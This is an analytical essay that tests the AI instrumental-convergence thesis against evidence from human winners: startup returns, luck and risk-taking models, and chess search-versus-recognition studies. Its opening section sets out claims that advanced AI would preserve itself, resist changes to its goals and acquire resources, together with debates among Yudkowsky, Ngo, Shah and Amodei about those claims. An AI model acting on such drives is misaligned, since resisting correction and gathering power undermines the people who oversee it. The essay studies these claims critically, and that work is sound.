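# Do top performers in winner-take-all competitions plan more consequentially?

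## The claim about powerful agents and how human winners could test it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, electricity, computers, money and continued existence would help both an agent whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to fill warehouses with paperclips. Writers on AI risk developed the thesis to predict how machines far more capable than people would behave when nobody knows the machines' goals.

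Nobody can yet observe such machines, but chess champions, professional poker players, traders, company founders and generals are also agents that get results, and they leave records. If the ablest of them look further ahead, gather more resources and keep more options open than their rivals do, that gives the thesis some support. If they don't, its defenders need to explain why.

### The thesis as Omohundro and Bostrom stated it

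The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He expected such systems to model their own operation, improve themselves, clarify their goals and turn those goals into a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Almost all of them would then protect that function from modification. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Most goals need matter, energy or computation, and more of these resources usually allows a better result, so Omohundro concluded in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that a rational system will form subgoals about resources whatever it values.

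The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into an explicit thesis. Some means, wrote Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists next year can work for its goal next year;
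- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, since a later self with other goals would work for other things;
- cognitive enhancement;
- technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
- resource acquisition.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. He gave the example of people with all sorts of aims who file tax returns without having a drive to do so. They file because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of nearly any aim.

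Other things equal, Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise these means, and researchers could look for that trend in people. But he also expects exceptions where an agent competes with others of similar power. It may not be worthwhile for such an agent to invest in more resources at all, and a late starter may find that rivals already hold everything worth having. Nearly every human contest is of this kind. Bostrom's boldest predictions concern an agent with no serious opponent, so a weak result among evenly matched people would count against a general version of the thesis much more than against his.

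He also notes that people accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, such as status, mates, friends and influence. A billionaire trader who keeps trading may simply like being rich. In that case the money is part of the goal, and we learn little about means from it.

### The dispute over planning

Neither list includes planning. In the argument, planning is how an agent discovers that resources or survival would help. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the most forceful claims about this. He debated the AI researcher Richard Ngo in writing in September 2021. In that debate, "consequentialism" means consequentialist planning, which is predicting the effects of possible actions and choosing those that lead to a wanted outcome. It does not refer to the moral theory of the same name.

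In the transcript of his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky grants that humans contain only "fragments of consequentialism". He argues that what people do still works to the extent that those fragments add up to something that imperfectly resembles consequentialism, and because they do. He gives the example of a person who gets food in one environment and gets food again in a quite different one. Different starting points lead to the same end, so something inside the person must in effect be searching for movements that end in a meal, whatever else it does along the way.

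He backed this by comparing a hunter-gatherer with a book of regulations. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal may require complicated behaviour. To match the hunter-gatherer, a rulebook would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that", whereas an agent that models the world and searches for actions can work out what to do as situations arise. Ngo accepted this but disagreed about where human ambition comes from. He suggested that people seek power mainly because evolution rewarded behaviour very like power-seeking, and that human goal-seeking runs on deeply ingrained emotions and reward signals. He also thought that being a chief executive takes motivation and coherence over long periods, while mathematics relies more on recognising patterns. If Ngo is right, we can learn something about human evolution from a ruthless, far-sighted tycoon,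 but rather little about intelligence in general.

Ngo also worried that the claim had no definite content, and he had asked for impressive advance predictions as a way to find out. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Yudkowsky objected that this was the wrong standard. He argued that nobody should expect probability theory to produce a discovery like that of Neptune, and that the proper question is how we know that something in the world comes close to the abstraction. Ngo answered that we first have to ask whether the abstraction makes sense at all. He wanted evidence that "consequentialism" was a sharp concept rather than an evocative metaphor. He thought a full explanation would be the most reliable evidence, and asked for predictions as a fallback. Yudkowsky's objection has some force, but somebody still has to say what a close approximation to consequentialism would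 look like in a chess player or a founder, and how it would differ from a poor one.

In the same log, the AI researcher Rohin Shah described the claim more concretely and agreed with it. On this account, high-impact plans come from forecasting what might happen, considering obstacles and looking for ways around them, and long lists of shallow heuristics are unlikely to be enough. However, Shah expected heuristics to become less shallow gradually, and took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper break between heuristics and real planning. If Shah is right, each step up in human ability should bring a little more planning. Good and great competitors may both be on the same side of a sharp break, though, in which case a comparison between them could find no difference even if the break exists.

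Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected the strong form of the argument in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay warns that AI will "test who we are as a species", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. But he argues that those who think power-seeking is inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about high-level incentives for a proof. He says the argument rests on a hidden assumption that an AI model pursues one narrow, coherent goal in a clean, consequentialist manner, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complicated.

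Critics replied that convergence already usefully describes markets, games, computer security and conflict among people. They argued that if present AI systems do not fit the pattern, it is because they are not yet very powerful. Amodei's defenders answered that an agent can have an incentive, fully understand it and still not act on it, as many capable people do. They added that experts in established fields mostly recognize the right move immediately, and that laborious reasoning about consequences is more typical of novices.

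The critics answer that people fail at planning for many reasons, so we learn little about what planning can do from ordinary failure and mediocrity. They suggest looking at the winners of cut-throat competitions that leave room for outliers (competitors whose results lie far above even those of other successful competitors) and set no artificial limits on time or resources. Taken literally, this proposal makes the contests with the best records less suitable. Chess, for example, has a clock and gives each side sixteen pieces. Business and war fit the description much better, but the evidence from them is far messier.

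### Three behaviours that researchers can measure

"Thinks like a consequentialist" is too loose to count. Three narrower behaviours are easier to observe.

Planning depth is how many steps ahead a decision-maker looks. In board games it is naturally measured in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. Elsewhere the closest measures are a time horizon or the number of contingencies someone has planned for, and both are cruder.

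Resource accumulation means building up money, material, territory or control beyond what the next action requires, so an army that gathers only the fuel it needs for tomorrow's advance doesn't count.

Option preservation means choosing actions that keep many later options available. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom lists it by name, but it is closely related to two goals they do list, self-preservation and resource acquisition. An agent that no longer exists has no options, and money is useful largely because it keeps many options open. Later theorems on power-seeking gave the idea a mathematical form.

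The three can conflict. A chess player who calculates deeply may give up a pawn for an attack. A founder who spends the company's last cash on a factory gains an asset but loses the freedom to change course. Bostrom describes cases in which an agent does better by binding itself, because others won't strike bargains with a party they can't trust to keep them. So evidence that great competitors plan deeply would not show that they hoard resources, and they could commit early and irrevocably while still planning.

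### The same action from a plan or from a habit

Another drawback of watching what winners do is that the same action can come from explicit planning or from a learned policy. Explicit planning means working through possible futures at the time of the decision, in the head, on paper or in a computer search. A learned policy is a trained habit or rule that gives a good action directly. For example, suppose two drivers turn left at the same junction. The first has just thought about the roads ahead, guessed that the bridge will be slow at this hour and judged the left turn quicker. The second turns left because she has done so every morning for ten years.

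Someone watching from the pavement couldn't tell the two apart. The habit may even be the better guide, since it draws on ten years of mornings at the bridge rather than one guess. The other two behaviours can also come from habit. If the second driver fills her tank every Friday whatever the gauge shows, and always leaves ten minutes early, she is accumulating a resource and preserving an option without forecasting anything.

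A closed road distinguishes a driver who plans from one who relies on habit, at least for a while, because only the planner looks for another route. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on much the same test for an AI system with a shallow grasp of cause and effect, which should fail when given a case slightly outside its training data. Researchers who study people can do something similar by giving competitors unfamiliar positions. They can also ask competitors to think aloud, or cut the time available and see how much skill remains.

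Habits can also come from planning done earlier or by someone else. The driver may have planned her route carefully ten years ago, or copied a neighbour who did. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on AI alignment, makes a parallel point about large language models, that the usual explanation of a skilful output is that a human would have written it. Evidence that grandmasters play largely by recognition would not refute Yudkowsky's claim, because he was talking about whatever produces the performance, including any search that shaped the habit. It would count against the simpler claim that the best performers do the most explicit planning at the moment of choice.

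### Contests in which the winner takes nearly everything

In a winner-take-all contest, one or a few entrants receive nearly all the reward, so rank matters more than absolute performance. For example, hardly anybody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, even if it is almost as good as the best.

The results can be very lopsided. Of all the companies that the startup investor Y Combinator has funded, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total market value, according to Daniel and Todd's research review, *How much does performance differ between people?* If 200 such companies were worth $300 million in all, one would be worth over $200 million and the other 199 would average about half a million each, a ratio of roughly 400 to 1. Output is much more even in most work. Among cooks and mail carriers, the top 1% account for 3 to 3.7% of total output. Across fields with more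 skewed results, that share ranges from 4% to over 80%.

Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, traces such returns to two causes, exponential growth and thresholds. A company that grows slightly faster than its rival ends up far larger, and a runner who wins by a tiny margin still gets the whole gold medal. In both cases, a small difference in performance produces a huge difference in reward. The 400-to-1 gap therefore doesn't show that the winning founders planned 400 times as well, or even noticeably better. Daniel and Todd distinguish performance judged in hindsight from performance that someone could have predicted, and their review left them slightly less confident that extreme predictable differences are widespread. Todd's summary for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), describes the differences as important but often oversold.

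### Which competitors to compare

Evidence about winners comes from three comparisons, and they are not equally useful here.

Most studies compare winners with losers because those data are the easiest to get. But losers include people who lacked basic competence or money, or who fell ill. If founders of failed companies planned less, that would fit instrumental convergence, but it would equally fit the idea that organised people do better than disorganised ones, so Amodei could accept the finding without changing his view.

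Comparing the very best with the merely good is a more direct test. Both camps agree that competent people plan to some extent, but the thesis also predicts that the pattern strengthens as ability rises, which is visible only among people who are all able. Y Combinator's companies are roughly this kind of sample, since it accepts only about 1% of applicants. The drawback is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a study includes only people who already score high on a trait. Height helps enormously in basketball, but among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall, it is a much weaker guide to who plays better. A clear difference in planning between grandmasters and strong masters would therefore be rather strong evidence of an effect, while finding no difference would be only weak evidence against one.

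Comparing repeated winners with one-time winners helps control for luck, which matters a great deal in contests that reward bold gambles. Suppose 1,000 people enter a pure lottery with ten prizes twice. Each draw has ten winners, but someone wins both draws in only about one of every ten such pairs. Repeated wins are therefore hard to get by luck alone. They are stronger evidence of ability in chess, where every game starts level, than in business, where a first success brings money, allies and attention that make a second one easier.

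Testing the claim about powerful agents requires comparing the very best with the merely good, using repeated wins to identify the very best. Comparing winners with losers can serve as a first check, since a behaviour that does not differ between those groups is unlikely to explain much about differences among top performers. Whichever groups researchers use, they should record the planning before the result is known, because founders who have just sold a company for a billion dollars, for example, will usually remember having had a plan whether or not they had one.

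## How winner-take-all contests select for luck and risk-taking

In a contest with a single big prize, the top performers can differ from other good competitors in ways that have nothing to do with ability. A habit that lowers people's average results can still be very common among the winners if it also makes results more variable. Anyone who wants to learn about planning from champions and billionaires has to allow for this before drawing conclusions.

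### Gamblers and planners

Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest, of whom 900 plan carefully and 100 gamble. The planners' scores form a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them score between 0 and 2. The gamblers' scores form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so their scores are lower on average but vary much more.

| Score to beat | Planners above it | Gamblers above it | Gamblers' share |
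|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 37 | 8% |
| 2 | 143 | 25 | 15% |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 44% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 88% |

Someone who only wants to score above 1 should plan, since half of the planners manage it and only 37% of the gamblers do. To score above 4, though, a planner has to land three standard deviations above the planners' average, which happens about once in 740 attempts. A gambler has to land only one and a third standard deviations above the gamblers' average, which happens about once in 11. Gamblers average one point less, but their wider spread helps them more as the target score rises. The two effects cancel at a score of 1.5, and above that gambling gives the better chance.

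First prize goes to a gambler practically every time. The best of the 100 gamblers typically scores around 7.5, and the best of the 900 planners only about 4.2. Gamblers also get most of the lowest scores, with about 25 of them below −2 compared with one planner. A researcher who studied the ten or so people above 4 would find that nine of them gambled, compared with fewer than 4% of the people who scored between 1 and 2. This difference between the best and the good is real and very large, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that gambling makes people better at the contest.

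The gamblers may have planned too. If only the winner gets a prize, a person who works through the consequences will choose the wider spread of outcomes on purpose, so boldness among winners is poor evidence that they don't think like consequentialists. The example fits less well with the other two behaviours, resource accumulation and option preservation. Reserves and open options mostly protect people against bad outcomes, and that protection is of little use in a contest where second place gets nothing.

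### How many rivals it takes for risk to pay

Economists had long conjectured that winner-take-all contests eliminate cautious players. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that whether this happens depends on how many people compete at once. In their main model, players from a very large population meet in random groups of a fixed size. Each player inherits a preference for one lottery. The player with the highest result in each group wins, and only winners have offspring, who inherit their parent's preference.

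One of their examples compares a sure payoff of 1 with a gamble that pays 2.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1. When the two are paired, the sure payoff wins two times out of three, so the cautious type takes over across generations.

One such gambler in a larger group of safe players still wins a third of the time, because a payoff of 2.5 beats the safe payoff of 1 however many safe players there are. A third is a fair share of wins in a group of three, and more than a fair share in any larger group. With four players, though, gambling does not take over from every starting point. If three of the four gamble, the one safe player wins whenever all three gambles fail, which has a probability of 8/27, or about 30%, compared with a fair share of 25%. With five or more players, the gamblers win more than their fair share in every possible mix.

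Small groups don't consistently favour caution either. A different gamble, which pays 1.5 with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise, also averages 1, and it beats the sure 1 two times out of three. In a pair, the winning margin doesn't matter, only how often each option comes out ahead. The three lotteries form a circle, since the gamble on 2.5 usually loses to the sure 1 but beats the gamble on 1.5 five times out of nine. So competing in pairs doesn't generally lead a population to evolve a taste for risk.

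In Dekel and Scotchmer's terms, one lottery tail dominates another if, from some score upward, it offers at least as good a chance of beating each score, and a strictly better chance of beating the lowest of those scores. When groups are large enough, the winning result nearly always comes from this upper range, so the tail-dominating lottery takes over however bad its other outcomes are. The gamblers in the first example tail dominate the planners from just above 1.5.

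The result weakens if everybody plays in one contest. A lottery that pays 1 or 2 with equal chances is better than one that pays 0 or 2 with equal chances. But in a big enough field somebody almost always gets a 2, and both lotteries are equally likely to produce one, so the better lottery has almost no advantage in winning the contest. For risk to prevail in a single large contest, Dekel and Scotchmer's theorem needs a stronger condition: the gamble can reach scores the safe choice never reaches. A habit that turns disasters into mediocre results could therefore help the people who have it without affecting who wins.

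Their model is about inheritance, and they say the evidence that human males acquired a taste for risk this way is at best indirect. But the same arithmetic applies if people copy winners or a researcher picks winners to study.

The organisation theorist James March (1991), in *Exploration and exploitation*, reached a similar conclusion about firms. He modelled each firm's performance as normally distributed and asked what helps one firm finish first. Against a single rival, only average performance matters, so a firm with the same average gains nothing from more variable results. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, and in the limit the average becomes irrelevant. The gambler from the first example beats a single planner only 38% of the time, but finishes first against 99 planners about 12% of the time, compared with an equal share of 1%.

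March also considered how knowledge affects performance. Learning and standard techniques often make results more reliable. If they only remove bad outcomes, the chance of finishing first stays about the same. If they also remove some of the exceptionally good outcomes, a better-informed firm can do better on average but come first less often. March thought that more data and more detailed analysis would probably improve reliability faster than average returns. Whether deeper planning has the same effect depends on the activity. In chess, looking further ahead presumably helps players find brilliant moves as well as avoid blunders. In a new market, thorough analysis might mostly lead people to reject unusual ideas, including some that would have been very profitable.

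Competitors can also choose how much risk to take. March expected weaker firms to give up some average performance for a better chance at an exceptional result, which would force stronger firms to do the same. Fund managers ranked against one another have the same incentive. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) examines this problem in contests meant to select on merit, where raising the bar or adding candidates can filter out mediocre candidates but also gives them more reason to gamble.

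### Why the top performer may not be the ablest

Even if everyone takes the same amount of risk, luck can keep the most able competitors from being the top performers. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows how with a simple model. Each firm is equally likely to have high skill, worth 1 point, or low skill, worth 0. Its performance is its skill plus luck.

If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a higher score is always stronger evidence of skill. A firm that scores 2 has an 82% chance of being highly skilled, and one that scores 4 has a 97% chance. But if luck has a long tail, so that extreme luck is rare but not vanishingly so, a higher score can be weaker evidence. With the long-tailed distribution that Denrell and colleagues use in their simulations, the chance of high skill is 71% at a score of 2, 63% at 4, and 55% at 10. To score 10,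 a skilled firm needs 9 points of luck and an unskilled one needs 10. In a long tail these are almost equally common, so a score of 10 is very weak evidence of skill.

Long tails of this sort can arise when early success makes later success more likely. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which performance depends on merit and on how strongly circumstances reinforce early results. Merit varies less than reinforcement because earlier rounds of selection have removed most of the weak performers. The highest results then go mainly to people whose early luck was strongly reinforced. People just below the top needed less of that luck, so they have the highest expected ability. For example, Microsoft got an early foothold in computing through an introduction to IBM's chairman, and customers then kept choosing its products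 for compatibility, according to Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy*.

The best illustration comes from data on 8,297 pop music acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to reach only between 40 and 45, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next result. Regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one, would explain why the top acts fell back, but it wouldn't normally explain why they fell behind acts that had done worse. Liu and Tsay also cite a study of earnings in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less.

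Pop songs are a rather extreme case, because people choose them partly for being popular. Denrell and Liu show in *The Outcome-Quality Dip* that under those conditions a higher market share can indicate lower expected quality. The effect of early luck also seems to be limited. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues ran field experiments on whether success breeds success. According to Lab Manager's *Study Shows Success Breeds Success*, unearned early success may produce unequal achievement among similarly qualified people, but larger amounts of initial success did not produce greater success later.

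If able people plan more, a study of the most extreme winners in such a field could find less planning at the top than just below it, even though planning helps. This is less likely in chess, where one lucky game can't change a player's rating much.

### What distinguishes world-class performers

There is now good evidence that the predictors of performance can change direction near the top. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult international top performers in fields including sport, science, classical music and chess. They compared these with 66 studies of young and sub-elite performers.

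In the second group, people who did well early and practised their own discipline more tended to perform better, which fits the familiar advice. Among the best adults, however, world-class performers had practised their own discipline less and other disciplines more than those just below them, and had progressed more slowly in their early years.

Güllich and colleagues report these differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group is above about 69% of the lower group. The effects for practice in other disciplines were 0.51 in athletics, 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music. The effects for slower early progress were 0.43 in athletics, 0.41 in science and 0.56 in chess. The differences are moderate, and the two groups overlap a great deal.

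The samples differ greatly in size. The figures on athletes' practice come from a meta-analysis of 812 world-class and 1,496 national-class adults. One of the science comparisons sets 45 German Nobel laureates against 307 winners of the country's highest national science award. The chess comparison has only 24 people, 15 who had ranked in the world's top three and 9 who had ranked fourth to tenth. On Elo, the standard chess rating, the top-three group averaged 48 points higher at their peak but 62 points lower at age 14.

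Across the whole population of young athletes, early success still predicts later success. Athletes who reach international junior championships are about 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach the senior ones. But they make up less than 1% of young athletes, and more than 70% of senior internationals come from the rest.

Güllich and colleagues argued that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean could have produced their results, because neither would make a predictor change sign. They are right about range restriction, but other kinds of selection can reverse a correlation. Suppose a national team picks players partly on their youth record and partly on their present strength. A player with a poor youth record has to be stronger now to get a place, so within the team the players with the worst youth records will tend to be the strongest. This would happen even if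 early success predicted strength among all players. Sports academies, scholarships and professorships might well work this way, so it is unclear from the data how much a slow and varied start helps.

Güllich and colleagues offer three causal explanations. Trying several disciplines may help people find the one that suits them, teach them to learn better, or protect them from burnout and injury. If the first explanation is right, many world-class performers benefited early in life from something quite like option preservation, though these data don't show whether they or their parents kept the options open on purpose.

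Although the review didn't measure planning, it gives reason for caution about studies that compare experts with novices and assume the trend continues among top performers. A behaviour that distinguishes good competitors from poor ones may be unrelated to performance among the best, or related to it in the opposite direction.

### Survivors and small differences

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from those who got through a selection while ignoring those who did not. It is the main weakness of business books that study only great companies.

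Liu and Tsay discuss a case in which survivors seem to have learned something when they have only been lucky. Young firms fail at a rate that first rises with age and then falls. A model without any learning produces this pattern, though it is usually explained by survivors learning from their mistakes. In the model, each firm's resources move up and down at random, and the firm closes if they run out. Firms with early bad luck close, which raises the failure rate. Firms with early good luck build up enough resources that they are unlikely to close, so the failure rate later falls.

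In this model the old firms hold large reserves even though no firm ever decided to save. If a researcher found that long-lived companies had more cash than short-lived ones, the cause might therefore be luck rather than a policy of saving. To tell which, the researcher would have to know how much cash each firm kept when it could have spent it.

Selection also makes the survivors more alike. If a school system applies the same standards to its staff round after round, those who remain are very skilled, but the differences between them are small. March and a co-author tested this idea in 1977 on the careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin. According to Liu and Tsay, the chances of promotion or dismissal didn't vary noticeably between superintendents, and their careers looked close to random. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* likewise argues that luck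 matters especially when contestants are roughly equal.

This is why range restriction is such a problem for studies of champions. Suppose planning ability and performance have a correlation of 0.5 among everyone who takes up a game, which is strong by the standards of psychology. Among the top tenth in planning ability, the correlation falls to about 0.23, and among the top hundredth to about 0.18. Each additional point of planning ability still improves performance by the same amount, but, like height among professional basketball players, planning ability varies too little in these groups to explain much of who wins. A study of about 30 people would usually detect a correlation of 0.5. Detecting 0.18 equally often would require about 250 people, far more than the ten players in a game's world top ten.

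### How many wins it takes to rule out luck

Looking only at people who win repeatedly filters out luck quickly when each contest is independent of the last.

Suppose 100,000 people enter a series of contests, and 1,000 of them are highly skilled. A skilled entrant wins a prize half the time, and an ordinary entrant wins one time in ten.

| Prizes in a row | Skilled entrants left | Ordinary entrants left | Skilled share |
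|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 9,900 | 5% |
| 2 | 250 | 990 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 | 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 62 | 10 | 86% |
| 5 | 31 | 1 | 97% |

Winning one prize is almost no evidence of skill here, because ordinary entrants far outnumber skilled ones. Someone who wins three in a row is more likely than not to be skilled, and someone who wins five in a row is almost certainly skilled.

That calculation gives the skilled entrants a fivefold advantage, which is realistic when an expert faces amateurs but not when a champion faces near-champions. If the skilled win 15% of the time and the others 10%, someone must win 12 prizes in a row before they are more likely than not to be skilled, and nobody in a field of 100,000 would get that far. Researchers would instead have to count each person's wins and losses over about 250 contests to recognise four out of five skilled players while wrongly picking out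 only one ordinary player in twenty. Chess and online poker players have records that long, but company founders do not.

Repeating the contest also removes luck more readily than it removes risk-taking. Among the 900 planners and 100 gamblers, the gamblers' expected share of those who score above 4 rises from 88% in one round to over 99% for two rounds in a row, because a gambler is far more likely than a planner to score that high in any round. Average scores are a better guide, since they include the bad rounds. Even so, it takes about 19 rounds before the best planner's average typically catches up with the best gambler's. Gamblers disappear sooner if losses carry over between rounds, as they do for people who bet everything they have on every wager.

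The reply fails more seriously when early luck persists. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms and replaced the worst-performing 10% with new ones in each period. When every firm got fresh luck each period, the proportion of highly skilled firms rose steadily, even with long-tailed luck. When each firm instead kept its initial luck for life and luck was long-tailed, the proportion rose at first, then fell back towards its starting level of 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20. Firms with permanent luck don't have to get lucky again each period, so eventually only the extraordinarily lucky ones remain.

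Most real careers fall between these two cases. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) uses data from ice hockey and an online music experiment to examine when a second success is weak evidence of quality, which can happen if the first success made the second more likely. But Meyer, Drugov and Möller point out in *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard* that giving extra resources to early winners can help the most talented reach the top, provided that early results reflect ability.

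## How far ahead strong players look in chess and other games

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether chess grandmasters look further ahead than the players just below them, or mostly recognise good moves from experience.

### Search and recognition

In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot started the debate over how far ahead strong chess players look. He showed players a position, asked them to think aloud while they chose a move, and counted the moves they mentioned. The world-class grandmasters chose better moves than the experts (strong players below master level) and chose them faster, but they looked barely any further ahead. De Groot attributed the difference to perception. He said the world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

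In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon argued that players store a huge number of "chunks", small groups of pieces that often stand together, and link some of them to moves that tend to be good. Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs run from 10,000 to 300,000. A chunk linked to a move is a small learned policy. Chase and Simon thought masters also search ahead and recognise chunks in the positions they imagine.

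Dennis Holding disagreed. He thought strong players win by searching more, evaluating positions better and knowing more about the game. He also thought de Groot's groups were too small to reveal a difference in depth, and he was surely right about that. By Holding's reconstruction, de Groot's five grandmasters looked 5.4 plies ahead on average and his five experts 4.8. Even if that gap is real, a study this small would detect it only about one time in eight.

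Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, using one of de Groot's positions and 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels. The masters were rated 2200 to 2450 Elo, and each lower level covered 200 points. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent has about a 76% chance of winning.

| Players | Move quality (0 to 5) | Average depth (plies) | Deepest line (plies) | Positions examined | First moves considered |
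|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 35 | 4.2 |
| De Groot's experts | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 31 | 3.4 |
| Swiss masters | 4.6 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 58 | 3.2 |
| Swiss experts | 3.3 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 58 | 4.8 |
| Swiss Class A | 2.3 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 57 | 6.5 |
| Swiss Class B | 2.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 34 | 4.8 |

Better players looked further ahead on average, by about 0.6 ply for every 200 rating points. Neil Charness had earlier found a similar rate, 0.5 ply, among weaker players. The difference between Class B players and masters is about two plies, or one more move by each side. That is rather small for players more than 600 points apart, since a master should score about 97% against an opponent rated that far below.

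The depth of players' deepest lines didn't differ reliably between skill levels. A Class A player followed the longest line, 23 plies, and Gobet suspects the player didn't know when to stop because he couldn't judge the positions he was reaching. Masters were more selective than Class A players. They examined about as many positions but started from half as many first moves.

Depth also leaves much of the skill unexplained. Rating accounted for 29% of the variation in move quality, and still accounted for 18% after Gobet controlled for depth and the number of positions examined. Recognition presumably makes up much of the remainder, but he didn't measure it directly. He also tested only one position and no world-class players.

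There is little evidence on players nearer the top, and it suggests, if anything, that they search less deeply than masters. Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes to solve tactical positions. Masters rated around 2200 examined 52 positions on average and looked 5.1 moves deep, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23 and looked 3.6 moves deep. Results from two people are only a hint, but they fit Gobet's account of how knowledge affects search. Players who recognize familiar patterns can recall whole sequences of moves, which lets them search deeper with the same effort. They can also judge who stands better at the end of a line, so they don't need to search as deep. If players learn the sequences before they learn the evaluations, depth will rise with skill up to about master level and then fall.

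The difficulty of the position probably matters more. A player with enough knowledge can judge de Groot's position without looking beyond nine plies, so the best players had little reason to search further. In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used complex positions. Search depth, search speed and the number of positions considered all rose strongly with skill, and the figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that players switch between search and recognition depending on the task.

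In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players, including six grandmasters. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the other players, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

Masters also do much of their planning before the game, or borrow it from other people. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, estimated from 76,562 games that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. They describe this knowledge as compiled search, because it compresses decades of analysis into moves that a player can learn. A master in a known opening therefore benefits from planning without doing any at the time. Some neural networks now play strong chess with no search. Learned responses work less well in unfamiliar positions. Chassy and Gobet cite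 experiments in which players performed about 200 rating points worse in positions from openings they didn't play, enough to reduce a grandmaster to the level of a master.

### Chess with less time to think

Search takes time and recognition takes very little, so giving players less time should help show which one masters mainly rely on to win. If it is search, hurried masters should play much worse and lose much of their advantage over weaker players, but if it is recognition, their play should suffer little and the ranking of players should stay much the same.

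Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied the world champion Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams. He played four to eight opponents at once, which left him much less time for each move, yet he performed only about 100 points below his usual rating. Gobet and Simon took this small drop as evidence that chess skill depends more on recognition than on search. But van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, pointed out that the drop would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. So even if search is a small part of a champion's skill, it could still decide who becomes champion.

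In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied blitz tournaments, in which players have five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9). The skills that make people good at slow chess evidently make them good at fast chess too. Those skills may include search as well as pattern recognition, because a strong player can look a few plies ahead in five seconds, and the people who recognise the most patterns may also search best. Burns also found that blitz narrowed the gaps between players, but less among stronger players, as recognition theories predict.

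Van Harreveld and colleagues inferred instead that slow processes such as search matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. They found that differences in skill predicted results less well under shorter time limits, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. However, rushed players probably also make more random slips, which would make results harder to predict whether skill consists of search or recognition.

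Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared how often top grandmasters blundered in rapid games at the Monaco tournament, where they had under 30 seconds per move, and in classical games between the same players, where they had about three minutes. A move generally counted as a blunder if a computer program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones. They made 7.63 in blindfold games, which they played at about the rapid speed without seeing the board, but the difference between blindfold and ordinary rapid games wasn't statistically reliable.

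Chabris and Hearst called the increase in blunders substantial and took it as evidence for search. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that a sixfold cut in time had produced only 36% more blunders, as one would expect if masters rely mainly on recognition. The increase amounts to one extra blunder in about 14 games for a player who makes 40 moves a game. But the program detected only gross mistakes, and Gobet notes that top players lose games more by accumulating small errors, so the count may well understate how much hurrying harms their play. Neither side had said in advance how large an increase its theory predicted, so the result couldn't settle the dispute.

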